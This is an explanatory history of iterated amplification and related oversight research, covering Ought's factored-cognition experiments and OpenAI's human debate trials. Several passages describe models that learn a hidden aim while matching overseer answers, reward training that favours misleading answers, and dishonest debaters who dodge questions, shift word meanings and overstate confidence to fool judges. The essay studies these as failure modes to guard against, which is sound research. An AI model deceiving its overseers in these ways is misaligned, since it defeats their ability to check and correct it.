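# Why iterated amplification was scaled back and what it left behind

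## What iterated amplification proposed and what was expected of it

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to perform or judge. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answer, which makes it more useful in the next round. Paul Christiano developed the method in the second half of the 2010s, working as a researcher at OpenAI for much of that time. Around 2018 to 2020 it was a leading research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their users intend. By 2022 its main proponents had moved to other work.

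### The missing training signal

A machine learning system needs some measure of how well it is doing, such as a label or a reward. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that measure can come from. For some tasks a program can supply it, for instance by checking who won a game of Go. For others a person can supply it by labelling an image or judging how well a car drives. A third group of tasks includes setting economic policy, designing a transit system and securing a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or understand enough of what an AI system did to grade it. Training could in principle rely on the eventual results, but a transit design may take ten years to show how well it works, which is far too slow.

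Developers in this position tend to use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. They might measure user satisfaction, for example, instead of long-term benefit to society. But a system that optimises hard for high ratings may manipulate the people who give them. Christiano and his co-authors therefore treated the missing signal as a safety problem as well as a limit on what AI could do. They proposed building the signal from judgements that people can make.

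### The loop

Iterated amplification assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can still identify its smaller parts and can do the smallest ones unaided. Christiano and Amodei stated both assumptions in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). Someone who cannot defend a network of servers and routers can still divide the job into handling attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and combinations of the two. After enough further divisions, each part is as small as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

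Call the person H and the current model X. In the amplification step, H receives a question, puts a subquestion to X, reads the answer, chooses the next subquestion in the light of it, and after a fixed number of these writes a final answer. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this team of one person and several copies of the model. In the distillation step, X trains to produce the team's final answer directly from the question, without the consultation. The improved X then takes its place in the team and the cycle starts again:

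X_{t+1} = Distill(Amplify^H(X_t))

At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X learns only what a person can answer alone. H can then use X's answers to work through slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer too. To reduce the human time needed, the 2018 design included another model that imitated how H chose subquestions and combined answers. This imitator worked with X to generate X's training data.

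Suppose a person has ten minutes to decide which of two transit designs is better, and may ask four subquestions: which design serves riders better, which costs less, what could go wrong with the first, and what could go wrong with the second. Whoever takes the cost question also has ten minutes and may ask four subquestions, perhaps about construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to weigh costs now against costs later. If this continues for three levels below the original question, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 questions in total. At ten minutes each, they take 850 minutes of work, a little over fourteen hours.

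Nobody has to run the whole tree. The first model learns to reproduce what an unaided person answers in ten minutes. A person who consults that model four times does the equivalent of 50 minutes' work, and the second model learns to reproduce the result. The next round does the equivalent of 21 nodes, or 210 minutes' work, and the one after that 85 nodes, or 850 minutes. Distillation compresses each result into a single model call, so the person spends only ten minutes on a question in every round. A tree ten levels deep would hold about 1.4 million nodes and represent some 27 years of round-the-clock labour, but training would reach it in eleven rounds.

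That arithmetic assumes perfect copying, but a distilled model is usually somewhat worse than the team it imitates. Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an explainer with comments by Christiano on its earlier parts, says that a round is worth running only when amplification adds more to a system's ability than distillation loses.

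The finished model also does not have to reason the way the tree did. Christiano and colleagues regarded the decomposition as a way to produce training data, and expected the model to find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. The model therefore takes much less compute to run than the tree, but an overseer who approved every step of the tree has not necessarily inspected the steps the model takes.

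### HCH, factored cognition and AlphaGo Zero

If the loop ran forever and every distillation were perfect, the model's answers would match those of HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imaginary arrangement that Christiano described in 2016. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. Nobody could build HCH, but it gives the scheme a definite target and divides the safety problem into two questions. The first is whether HCH would give wise and well-meant answers, and the second is whether real training would bring a model close to HCH without giving it some other aim. Christiano offered HCH as the most precise stand-in he knew for what a person would conclude after full reflection, and he granted that it had plenty of problems.

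Whether HCH would work well depends on factored cognition, the idea that people can do hard thinking in small pieces, each handled by someone who sees little of the whole. Ought (2018), a non-profit research group that set out to test the idea, wanted the pieces to be small and mostly free of context, so that people who do not know the big picture can supervise them. Arithmetic divides easily. A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook looks much less promising, because a student who reaches it has spent weeks building up concepts that a newcomer with ten minutes lacks. Christiano and colleagues argued that a team of copies need only do slightly better than a single copy, since even a ten percent improvement gives the model something to learn from. They added that the copies can work one after another and have no office politics, and that human organisations often outperform individuals.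 The comparison with organisations is slightly too favourable, because employees, unlike the people in a factored tree, remember last month's work. Christiano and colleagues left a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work.

The existing system most similar to iterated amplification was AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. Christiano compared the two that October in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that proposes moves quickly, and a slow search that uses the network over 1,600 steps to find a better move. The network is then trained to predict what the search will choose, which makes the next search stronger. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. The two systems differ in what defines success. The rules of Go determine a winner even when both sides play at random,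 whereas in iterated amplification the only standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person splits questions and combines answers. Christiano intended this difference, because he thought that a search maximising some simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that giving a well-intentioned system longer to think might.

### Two hopes

Christiano wanted the trained system to stay aligned with the person who oversaw it and to compete with models trained in other ways, though it could achieve either goal without the other.

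Christiano used "alignment" to mean that the system tries to do what its user wants. Nguyen's explainer gives the example of a user who wants a wall painted blue. An aligned system tries to paint the wall the colour the user wants, and it is still aligned if it guesses the wrong colour. Christiano narrows the claim further in his comments there, saying that the scheme was meant to rule out intentional catastrophes but offered no guarantee against catastrophic mistakes.

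The argument for this hope is an induction. It starts with a person who has good intentions. If the model copies share those intentions, the team of person and copies should share them too. If distillation then preserves the intentions, the next generation of copies should also have them. Both steps are open to doubt. A group of well-meaning helpers can arrive at a plan that none of them would have endorsed as a whole. A model can also match its overseer's answers throughout training even if it has learned a different aim that happens to produce the same answers. One reader of Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of the approach.

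In the 2018 experiments, distillation worked by imitation, with the model copying the team's answers. Christiano told the research group AI Impacts in August 2019 (*Conversation with Paul Christiano*) that he normally pictured training the model to score well on a reward that the overseer defines. This kind of training can find strategies the overseer would never have demonstrated, which helps it compete, but it also favours any answer that looks good to the overseer, including a misleading one. The intended safeguard was that a person with many copies of the model to call on should be able to recognise when a single copy's answer is misleading.

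Christiano thought that if a safe method produced noticeably weaker or more expensive systems, companies and governments would be under pressure to use unsafe ones. He therefore wanted a competitive version of the scheme that developers could use every time they trained a system with deep learning. In a comment on Nguyen's text, he added that the rounds should run in parallel with ordinary training and take no longer. He thought the work would have some value even if it fell short of this, because aligned systems that lagged behind the best might still help people in important ways.

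Others found this hope harder to share. In the discussion under the AlphaGo Zero post, a commenter gave a 5 percent chance that building a highly general system through iterated amplification would take OpenAI at most twice as long as building one as fast as it could, and a 30 percent chance that it would take at most ten times as long. These figures were guesses, and they assumed a narrow version of the scheme in which distillation uses only supervised learning that has been made safe. But the reasoning behind them, that a search restricted to methods people can trust will probably do worse than an unrestricted one, applies more widely. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that could settle the question.

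### The programme in 2018 and 2019

The 2018 paper implemented the loop and tested it on five toy problems. In one, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where a given item ends up after *k* shuffles. This problem can be split because shuffling 2*k* times is the same as shuffling *k* times and then *k* times again. The other four involved evaluating chains of variable assignments, adding up a function's values over a pattern of inputs, measuring distances in a network of points, and finding the label of the cluster to which a point belongs. Instead of a human, a hard-coded program decomposed the questions, and it could look up basic facts about each problem. Models trained through the loop learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing program,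 whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. So the loop could be stable and efficient even though the model's training targets kept changing and there was no outside measure of success. The experiments shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, as the paper acknowledged.

OpenAI announced the work on 22 October 2018. It described the idea as being in its very early stages and said it was now scaling it up along with related methods, including debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Christiano also gathered his essays on the subject into an online sequence, *Iterated Amplification*, where he told readers that the intuitions behind the scheme might matter more than the scheme itself.

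Ought studied the human side of the question. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, formerly of a computational cognitive science laboratory at Stanford, gave it the mission to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* records a grant of $525,000 in May 2018 for research on deliberation and amplification, and the same funder added $1,000,000 in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020. Ought planned to begin with concepts and prototypes and move towards experiments and applications as results came in. By the end of 2018 it was running trials with human participants. Open Philanthropy said it made the first grant partly because Christiano was excited by Ought's plan and it trusted his judgement. He was one of the funder's technical advisers and made a grant to Ought himself, so the funding is better evidence of confidence in Christiano than of an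 independent judgement of his idea.

In the summer of 2019, Nguyen reported that many people considered iterated amplification the most complete agenda in AI safety. In December 2020, Evan Hubinger's survey *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) still based many of its entries on amplification. The best-known sceptics were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. By Christiano's account, they saw no reason why an amplified system would be aligned at all, and thought that his proposals merely moved the core difficulty elsewhere.

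Christiano's estimates were hopeful but loosely held. In 2017 he put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". In the interview of 13 August 2019 he gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve alignment completely on paper, in advance and with no extra engineering effort. That figure covered alignment as a whole, not his scheme in particular, though AI Impacts summarised him as "relatively optimistic" about iterated amplification too. Some of his optimism came from experience with algorithms, where he said clean problems mostly turn out to be either impossible or soluble within years or decades. He doubted that the eventual solution would look much like any pseudocode one could then write for iterated amplification, but he expected the two to share many subproblems. If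 the approach that seemed obvious to him failed, he expected to learn why by trying it.

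## Ought's experiments with people, 2018 to 2020

The toy problems in the 2018 paper were ones that a program could split into smaller problems. Ought wanted to find out whether people could split problems that had no known procedure for doing so. It had people play every part in the scheme, including those that AI systems would eventually take, because the language models of the time were too weak for them. Ought trained GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to break compound factual questions into simpler ones, search Google for each answer and combine the results. The system got about 30 percent of the questions right. On estimation problems, such as the number of cells in an adult frog of a very small species, the model's way of splitting the question matched a person's 15 percent of the time.

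Ought also used human participants to simulate how people might evaluate superintelligent systems, which did not yet exist. Jungwon Byun, who joined Ought as chief operating officer in June 2019, recalled in Latent Space's 2024 interview *Supervise the Process of AI Research* that some participants stood in for these systems and read a whole text. Others, who could read only a little of the text, had to evaluate their work. Stuhlmüller added that the same experiments could have used models if suitable ones had existed in 2017.

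In July 2018, Ought's *Progress update* (2018) still reported only informal experiments with one user at a time. These ran in Mosaic, a web application for splitting questions into trees of subquestions. Experiments with groups started that autumn.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment in which people wrote programs in relay. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 paper. Players worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and working code. An easy one asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document and began a program in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this took over the notes and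 the code. The chain ended when someone produced an answer that the Project Euler website accepted.

In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four.

Those poor totals partly reflect how little time each problem received. Forty-eight hours amounts to 288 turns, or about seven turns and 72 minutes per problem. A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for one of these puzzles, and the organisers expected the relay to be substantially slower. The average problem therefore received about as much labour as one programmer might have needed, with almost no extra time for reading other people's notes. Only 25 of the 40 problems had a chain of more than five people.

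The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program wrongly recorded a number's first digit as absent, and the mistake was still there when the program reached the last player. It was probably a major reason the chain failed. Somebody who had written the whole program might have found the error quickly, but each new player had only ten minutes and first had to learn what the program was for.

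Other chains went better. On a problem called Prize Strings, players built on each other's work and had the correct answer after three turns. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001. One participant remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same person made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which took ten minutes and required no understanding of the larger puzzle. In a second-hand story that circulated, the notes were mostly useless until one able player ignored them and solved the whole problem in a single turn. That does not fit Prize Strings, but it may well describe some of the other successes.

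Several things besides decomposition could have caused the failures. Ought acknowledged at the end of 2018 that the players differed greatly in skill, and that some could not have solved the problems alone even with unlimited time. Players usually needed several turns to learn that leaving their work in good order for the next person mattered more than making further progress. Most of the volunteers played only a few times, and nobody ran a proper comparison with programmers working alone. Goldhaber later judged that the relay had not been very informative about factored cognition, since the choice of problems, the make-up of teams or the software could have caused the failures.

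### Reading questions in a tree

In the relay, people worked in a line, and each player could see whatever the earlier ones had left. Iterated amplification calls for a tree, in which a person who takes a subquestion sees little else. Mosaic imposed this structure. In November and December 2018, Ought used Mosaic for seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Six sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. A participant usually had 90 seconds to answer a question or split it further before moving to another part of the tree.

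This was factored generation, because the participants split up the work of producing an answer. They finished only a few of the questions they attempted. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours of clock time, about twelve times as long. The sessions lasted one hour. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It reluctantly concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

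The sessions led to two changes in method. The 90-second limit had made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much text they could read and write, for example to 400 characters each way. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background knowledge and no time limit, who directly answered the subquestions that seemed least likely to teach the researchers anything.

An oracle does by hand roughly what the distilled model does in the full scheme. Ought was testing amplification without distillation, which accounts for some of the time and labour its trees required. The twelvefold overhead is therefore a poor guide to how much time and labour iterated amplification would take, though it does show how laborious the idea was to test before models were good enough to fill in the tree.

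### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation, in which people split up the work of judging somebody else's answer. For example, participants who might previously have been asked to list all the nouns in a sentence would now decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to that request.

Ought gave four reasons for the change. First, if experts can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding their abilities from small pieces. The same applies to machine learning systems trained end to end, on the final output alone, as long as somebody can evaluate that output. Second, judging is often easier than doing; checking a finished Sudoku, for example, is easier than solving one. Third, Ought had found that any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree. It could have shrunk the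 trees by letting oracles summarise most branches and letting an adversary pick the branches where decomposition looked likeliest to fail, but a set-up with experts and adversaries was already close to factored evaluation. Fourth, a learning system that cannot copy a demonstration exactly still needs some measure of how far short it has fallen, whereas a judgement that one answer is better than another provides a reward to train on.

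That last argument brought the experiments closer to the reward-based version of the scheme that Christiano usually had in mind. In 2019 Christiano, who sat on Ought's board, called Ought "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment".

The new experiments were games in which a judge had to answer a question, such as what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters of the review, a small part of the whole. Two experts who had read the full review each proposed an answer. One answered honestly, while the other tried to pass off a plausible falsehood. Neither could misquote the review or lie about where in the text a quotation came from. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions before choosing between their answers.

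The honest and the malicious expert both answered each of those questions, and a different judge, under the same limits, decided whom to believe. That judge could ask further questions, which other judges settled in the same way. A branch ended only when a judge picked an answer without asking anything. If every judge used all six questions, a tree three levels deep below the original question would contain 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 decisions. Ought was testing whether the top judge would consistently choose the honest answer, even against a strong malicious expert.

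By the autumn, according to *Progress update October 2019* (2019), more than 60 people were together spending over 150 hours a week on these games, at an advertised pay of $25 an hour. This was a much more serious effort than the relay, and participants could build up skill over months. Even so, Ought reported that it had not yet shown factored evaluation to work reliably on reading comprehension.

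One tree ran for more than two months without reaching a decision at the top. It had grown to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, and 22 people had worked on it. Ought presented this as an extreme case, but the trees grew large even though Ought had hoped that evaluation would need smaller ones than generation. It responded with a variant called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed to follow a single path down the tree and concede everything else. This let games finish, but the result depended on the experts choosing a path that contained the decisive point.

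Ought had also expected that players with clear rules and regular feedback would discover good strategies for themselves. They found some clever tactics, but many worked only for Pitchfork reviews or exploited details of the rules. Ought concluded that a few people with some training in probability and logic would have to design strategies full time. Even skilled participants occasionally misread a question or a passage, and one mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought therefore decided to give each subtask to several people and combine their answers.

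The most consequential strategy came from William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, and Mati Roy, a contractor who helped with the experiments' logistics. They proposed having the experts write a complete argument in advance, in a standard format, and then checking it piece by piece. This removed the open-ended questioning that had made the trees grow, and the strategy became the basis of Ought's last published study of factored evaluation.

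### Film reviews, one step at a time

Saunders, Owain Evans and three colleagues at Ought published that study in January 2020. For each trial, an "expert", in practice an Ought employee, read a randomly chosen film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 percent confident either that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, whether or not it was true. In the fullest version, several subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A different expert added quotations meant to rebut each step.

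The judges never saw the review or the whole tree. One group saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was given those quotations. At least four people judged each step.

Turning these estimates into a verdict required two settings. The first was a percentile, which determined how much weight the more sceptical judges carried. If four judges gave 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, for example, the 25th percentile was 17.5 percent. The second was a threshold that the estimate at the chosen percentile had to exceed for the step to count as valid. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, because accepting a false claim was more dangerous than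 rejecting a true one. Recall was the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy was the share of all verdicts that were right.

The analysis covered 2,722 individual judgements across 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. For comparison, some judges saw only the main claim (depth 0), and others saw the main claim with quotations but no subclaims (depth 1). The full trees (depth 2) averaged 4.2 steps. After seeing the data, the researchers chose the percentile and threshold for each depth that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 percent.

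| What the tree contained | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: claim alone | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1: claim and quotations | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2: claim, subclaims and quotations | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

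The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two extra trees, which makes 51.

At depth 2 the method filtered out bad arguments, rejecting 24 of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. It accepted eleven claims, ten of them true, for a precision of 0.91. With so few acceptances, one more false claim among the eleven would have lowered the precision to about 0.82.

The results also depended heavily on the settings. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29 percent, accuracy was 0.67. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, accuracy was 0.59 and precision fell to 0.60. With the median judgement and a threshold of 75 percent, accuracy was 0.55 and recall was only 0.25. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The depth-0 row gives an idea of how much fitting the settings inflated the scores. Judges who saw only the claim were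 guessing, with a median estimate of 50 percent for both true and false claims, yet well-chosen settings gave them perfect precision and an accuracy of 0.55.

The judges disagreed widely about the same step, which explains much of this sensitivity. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50 percent even for false claims. The best settings compensated by using the 1st percentile of the estimates, which is close to the lowest estimate when seven or eight people judge a step. In effect, a step failed if one person put it below about 23 percent.

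The most important comparison for iterated amplification was between depth 1 and depth 2, because the scheme relies on deeper trees doing what shallow ones cannot. Depth 2 produced 34 correct verdicts out of 49, and depth 1 produced 33 out of 51. Ought said its results did not show whether the two differed. Some depth-2 judges could also read more text than the depth-1 judges, which should have helped them.

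### How a false claim got through

To study the errors, the researchers used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, and nine false claims passed. One of them, in Ought's simplified wording, was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached a worldwide audience even though China had banned the film. Its four subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban.

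The reviewer was excited that the film's artistic treatment of history was reaching people. The four subclaims together seem to establish the main claim, but none of them connected this excitement to the politics. The judges who checked the step from the subclaims to the main claim did not notice the gap. Other judges looked at the quotations and had no reason to object, because the mistake was not in any of the subclaims. Since no judge had identified a weak link, the claim passed under the weakest-link rule.

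Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false positives. The expert writing rebuttals could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and quoting the review cannot show that evidence is missing from it. Ought proposed letting experts make their own claims in rebuttals, which would probably have caught this error, but did not test the change.

Another false positive points to a difficulty that would be harder to fix. The claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer was describing immature adults. Write *S* for the claim, *q* for the quotations and *t* for the full review. Claims of this kind had roughly the following pattern:

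P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The quotations alone make the claim more likely than not, but someone who has read the review can be almost sure it is false. The evidence against it was scattered through a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could hold only 200. One piece of that evidence was that a member of the group had graduated from college. True claims had the same problem. A review may convey that a film is good through a long, sympathetic description of its heroine's troubles, without any one sentence praising it. Evidence spread out like this was one reason 12 true claims failed at these settings, though mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12.

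Ought expected larger trees to leave room for these subtleties, and hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually handle whole collections of books. The weakest-link rule makes this difficult. If the steps of a true argument pass or fail independently, a recall of 0.42 over 4.2 steps means that each sound step passed about 81 percent of the time. A tree of depth 5 with similar branching would have around 150 steps, and each sound step would have to pass 99.4 percent of the time for the tree to accept even 42 percent of true claims. Deeper trees might achieve that if they made every step much simpler, as factored cognition is meant to do. In this study many steps were still complicated, and complexity contributed to eight of the nine false positives.

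### Negative or inconclusive

Ought had announced further work in which someone other than the claim's author would build the trees, rebuttals would take the form of claims, and settings would be fixed in advance. The work was also meant to show clearly that depth 2 beats depth 1, but none of it appeared. Owain Evans had announced the film-review study on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Around 2023 Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had long contributed to debates about alignment, asked there whether this had been the final update. He thought the experiments "do not seem very conclusive" and wanted to know what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes that rely on factored cognition. By September 2025 nobody had replied under the post.

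In November 2020, Ought mentioned that it had wrapped up the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, so the study and its list of next steps appeared after the experiments had stopped. Ought had moved on to Elicit, then a forecasting tool, but did not say that factored cognition had failed. Its *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) described factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven" and said that AI systems would probably need something similar to exceed human performance on hard qualitative questions. When somebody asked in August 2022 whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching factored cognition, Ought staff were not sure, though they could name a few interested researchers at other organisations.

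By then some people in the field had simplified the story to say that Ought had tested whether people can factor problems and found that they cannot. Their main evidence was the relay, and they thought its outcome was obvious to anyone who had worked in a company. But before anyone had played, a researcher who was more hopeful about amplification had also expected the relay to struggle. This researcher guessed that a puzzle that takes one person about five hours would take a relay more than 250 hours, or 1,500 players, and that a 45-minute puzzle would be much more feasible. If supporters and sceptics both predicted a poor result, getting one gives little reason to prefer either view.

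Ought's experiments never tested whether practised participants with enough time to finish their trees did better as the trees grew deeper, so "failed" is not a fair description. The relay used beginners and gave most problems too little time. The SAT sessions ended before most of the trees were finished. The Pitchfork games had experienced players, but Ought published no success rate for them. The film-review study stopped at depth 2 with 49 trees, a sample so small that chance alone could move the accuracy by about 13 percentage points either way.

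The experiments still gave supporters some reason for concern. Practice did not produce the good ways of splitting questions that Ought had expected. Judges with little context disagreed even about short arguments, and they missed errors that somebody with the whole text would have seen. Having a model take over the lower levels of the tree does not remove these problems, because a model that learns from such judgements also learns their mistakes. The evidence leans slightly against the hope that ordinary people with a few minutes each can check an expert's reasoning. The experiments provide much less evidence about trained people or capable models, which Ought had little or no opportunity to test. In June 2026, Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning* that it was still an open question how far to check an AI system's process and how far its outputs.

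## Debate experiments at OpenAI and the problem of hidden errors, 2019 to 2020

While Ought's participants were judging album and film reviews, a team at OpenAI was testing debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The team wanted rules under which the honest side would reliably win. It fixed several weaknesses in the rules but found no way to handle long arguments whose errors neither side can locate. Such arguments are also a problem for iterated amplification.

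### One path through a large tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both copies are trained to win.

In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can think of nothing else that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument and don't list everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The researchers argued that if both debaters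 play well, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree of points and counterpoints, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better. This depends on their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Debate grew out of an attempt to understand amplification, and the two methods rely on much the same tree of questions. Amplification builds the tree up from small questions. In debate, the models must already be able to navigate the tree, and the judge sees one path from the top down to a claim simple enough to check. Nobody inspects the whole tree in either method. People trust the answer because they expect a false conclusion to show up as a fault in some small part that somebody examines. A false argument whose parts nearly all pass inspection would therefore defeat both methods.

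Debate was also much easier to test with people. In an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Elizabeth Barnes, who had worked on the experiments with Christiano, said that simulating an amplification tree of 30 questions takes 30 people, none of whom can be allowed to know the whole context. A debate about the same tree takes two debaters and a judge. Barnes expected developers to train systems with something closer to amplification. She did not expect them to use debate, and thought Christiano mostly did not either, but she studied debate because it had "basically the same set of limitations". She thought Irving was more inclined to expect that debate itself would be used.

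### What the theory promised

The formal case for debate came from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can solve problems in the class P on its own. If one adviser gives it a solution to check, it can solve problems in NP, which includes P. With two opposing advisers and enough turns, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.

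Write *q* for the question, *H* for the judge and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the debaters' statements. Alice, who says that the answer is yes, has a winning strategy if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge agrees with her. Every PSPACE problem can take this form.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can supervise an enormous calculation. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are up to 2²⁰, or roughly a million. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two figures is wrong too. Bob identifies a wrong half, Alice splits it the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract a few figures and test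 whether that number is prime. Doubling the range adds one round. Amplification can in theory solve the same problems as debate, because PSPACE is also the class of problems that a recursion of polynomial depth can solve.

However, the proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Bob must always know which half contains the error, so he needs the exact count for every interval that comes up. Irving and colleagues called these results only analogies and noted that they left out both the judge's mistakes and the debaters' limits. In their one experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a classifier that had no other information about the image. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 percent with six pixels from a debate. Accuracy with debate fell to 74.4 percent when the dishonest program did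 not have to commit to a particular false label at the start. Requiring the dishonest debater to commit early became important again when people later debated in words.

### Physics questions and evasive experts

*Writeup* describes the debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran in the second half of 2019. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the problem argued before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one by any means the rules allowed. The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, as Ought did, but preferred physics because the judge then faces unfamiliar concepts as well as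 missing facts.

The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes with a debate. It had first planned to measure whether debate improved on the judges' unaided guesses, but adopted the stricter target because it wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage rather than a slight statistical edge.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on each. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked questions of their own to gain control of the conversation. The team changed the rules whenever it could identify the trick that debaters were using to win.

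| What the dishonest debater did | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Steered away from weak points | Each round narrows to one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
| Made true statements that together misled | Debaters may argue about which answer the statements support |
| Shifted the meaning of a vague term | Debaters may cross-examine each other |
| Kept returning to the same question to prolong the debate | Choosing the next claim costs a small part of one's score |
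| Overstated how certain something was | Scores reward accurate probabilities instead of wins |

The change in scoring addressed an incentive to overstate confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the debater who put the higher probability on the actual outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. A score that heavily penalises misplaced confidence removes this advantage.

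Barnes was most pleased with the addition of cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made an earlier statement. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water spills over only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases, and it does not. Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater could switch between these two meanings of "displacement" depending on which step was under attack. The saved copy has no information about which step is in dispute, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. Human players cannot be copied, so they approximated the rule by going back to the earlier statement and replaying the debate from there.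 In theory, cross-examination extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long proofs.

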